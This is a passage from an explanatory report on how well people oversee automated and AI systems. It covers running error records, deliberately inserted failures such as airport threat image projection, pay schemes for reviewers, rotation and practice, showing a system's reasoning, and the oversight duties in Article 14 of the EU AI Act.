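A trend display could show how fast a deviation is growing and how much margin remains. In the icing experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues, a gauge of the remaining control movement might have warned the eight pilots flying on autopilot who noticed the problem only when the stall began. None of the flight experiments above compared pilots with and without such a gauge.

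For a system that makes more errors over time, the equivalent is a running record of errors. Suppose an AI's error rate starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point with every 100 outputs. A reviewer who compares each 100 outputs with the previous 100 sees about one extra error, which is well within chance variation. After five increases, the last 500 outputs contain about 25 errors, compared with 10 at the original rate. That difference is nearly five standard deviations, so a reviewer who recorded the original rate can clearly see that the system has become less accurate.

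Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects an AI's reports on individual patients while a safety officer watches for a decline in the AI's performance. They did not test whether the officer would notice a decline.

A running record can also hide a decline in the system if the reviewer gets worse at the same time, as in the earlier example where the recorded error rate stayed at 8%. Inserting known errors would reveal this. A recorded rate of 8% suggests a true rate of 10% if the reviewer catches 80% of the inserted errors, but 20% if the reviewer catches only 40% of them.

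### Inserting failures on purpose

Airports already use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports do this to make rare threats appear more often, give feedback and measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

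People will probably miss a smaller share of targets if targets appear more often. Kunar reports that in the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. But part of the gain comes from people becoming more willing to report a target, which also produces false alarms. This happened when Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancer cells in the feedback images of their labelling experiment.

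Inserted failures also have to look real. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But 51 screeners who rated 600 of the images judged that 34% had a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of those because they looked odd, they caught only about 82% of the rest. The raters found these problems in 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with threats projected into bags. The researchers did not test whether projection helps screeners find real weapons.

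Inserting errors on purpose makes it faster to measure how many a supervisor catches. If a supervisor reviews 200 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes 250 working days to collect 50 errors. If 2% of the outputs contain an inserted error, it takes about 13. A supervisor who catches 44 of the 50 has an estimated detection rate of 88%, give or take about 9 points. Somebody must then remove the inserted errors that the supervisor missed before they do any harm.

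It is less clear how often to insert failures. In the coding-agent experiment, participants seemed to take extra care after a visible failure, but that care may have disappeared after a single correct output.

### Paying people to check

An organisation could pay people for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that reviewers gain little from checking outputs that are almost always correct, so a company must pay them more to do it.

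Take a reviewer who can either check an AI's output or pass it on unread. A check costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. The company cannot see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays a fee for each output that turns out to be correct. If a share p of the AI's outputs are wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the fee by 0.8p. The reviewer therefore checks only if

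0.8p × fee ≥ $1

Suppose each uncaught error costs the company $1,000. The amounts per output are then:

| AI outputs that are wrong | Fee needed | Average pay without checking | Average pay with checking | What checking saves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $11.25 | $12.25 | $80 |
| 1% | $125 | $123.75 | $124.75 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,248.75 | $1,249.75 | $0.80 |

When 1% of outputs are wrong, a check that takes $1 of effort saves $8. But the company has to pay nearly $125 to get that check, almost all of it for outputs that the AI got right, so it would do better to leave the outputs unchecked. When 0.1% are wrong, a check isn't worth the effort even if the company could get one for $1.

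Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that a fee of this kind must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks do not solve the problem, because the AI is also right on nearly all of the spot-checked outputs. More elaborate rules can be cheaper. In the example with 1% errors, the company could pay a bonus of about $221 only if all 100 outputs in a batch are correct, which works out at about $1.80 per output. With 0.1% errors, the same scheme costs about $13 per output. Yin and colleagues prove that, for any rule based only on accuracy, the cost grows without limit as errors become rarer.

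The proofs assume that pay cannot be negative. If the company could fine the reviewer $125 for each uncaught error, base pay of $1.25 per output would cover the effort of checking and the average fine at a 1% error rate. But few people would accept such a contract, and the fine would have to rise as errors became rarer.

Yin and colleagues propose inserting wrong outputs among the AI's own and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of outputs contain an inserted error, a reviewer who checks one of these corrects it 80% of the time, and the bonus is $25, then each check earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. The reviewer must not be able to recognise the inserted errors without checking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected in the past.

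Yin and colleagues simulated this approach using survey and protein data, and it gave equally precise estimates for about 70–80% less money than the alternatives. But they did not test it on people, and the simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the model assumes.

Wharton also recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time and all its errors fell in a known tenth of its tasks, the error rate in those tasks would be 10%. The company could then have those tasks checked for a fee of $12.50 and leave the others unchecked.

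People may also check because they are being watched. In *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, people missed fewer targets when a camera recorded them. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and target rarity had a far larger effect.

### Practice and rotation

Practicing the task by hand may help, as it seemed to for Kessel and Wickens's students when they moved from steering to watching. Practice with failures may also explain part of the improvement between rounds in the coding-agent experiment.

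A more reliable system gives people fewer failures to learn from. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skill. If each failure they work through teaches as much as they forget by leaving one case to the AI, the share is

share = 1/(1 + p)

where p is the AI's failure rate. At a failure rate of 10%, people must work 91% of the cases themselves, and at 1% they must work 99%. That would leave almost nothing for the AI to do.

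However, the formula assumes that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as working through a failure, the required share still rises as the AI improves, but only from about 65% to 66%. Applying the model to a real workplace therefore requires measuring how much people learn from cases the AI gets right.

Rotating supervisors is meant to counter the drop in attention during a watch. Replacing people after 20 minutes might have helped the two groups in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment that did worse late in the session, but Molloy and Parasuraman did not test this. Rotation could make slow failures harder to notice, because a new supervisor doesn't know what the reading was half an hour ago unless it was recorded.

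### Showing the system's reasoning

If a system shows how it reached its answer, a supervisor might spot a mistake without redoing the work. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested this with 193 people who chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid that was 65% or 90% reliable recommended one. Everyone saw the aid's scores for both vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated them.

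People who saw the calculation both accepted correct advice and correctly judged the information behind it 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people who saw only the scores. They also made their correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0. But seeing the calculation did not help them catch the rare errors of the 90% reliable aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for the scores-only group. The evidence was on the screen, because the chart lacked the symbol for any hazard the aid had overlooked.

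With the 65% reliable aid, people who saw the calculation rejected 76% of wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less closely when the aid was usually right. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers did not record eye movements, and the effect of reliability was not significantly larger with the calculation than without it (p = 0.12).

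Other experiments measure whether people follow advice rather than whether they catch errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) studied people steering a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid whose advice was right 87.5% of the time. When people were told beforehand which factors the aid considered, they followed its advice more often and performed better than people in an earlier study, who had followed it 71% of the time. The aid's method had also changed since then, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement. Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not help.

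People can get better results by following a good aid more often, even if they notice none of its errors. When there are only two options, a person who always follows an aid that is 87.5% reliable is right 87.5% of the time. Someone who follows it 71% of the time, regardless of whether it is right, is right only about 66% of the time.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2024) measured error detection directly in two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. One experiment varied what people learned beforehand, and the other varied how the screen presented the information. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. Design can therefore matter even when the AI stays the same, but these results are not enough to choose a design for a different checking task.

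### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, detect problems, intervene, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a change in the law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

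The experiments suggest that being aware of over-reliance does little to prevent it. Gegoff and colleagues told everyone that the aid was imperfect, and people still accepted about a third of the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants also knew that the automation could fail. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but don't have the power to do so.

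Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of failures that overseers must catch. A company could train its overseers, warn them about over-reliance and give them a stop button without learning how many errors they miss. The EU's rules for airport screeners, by contrast, require them to detect a minimum share of the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images.
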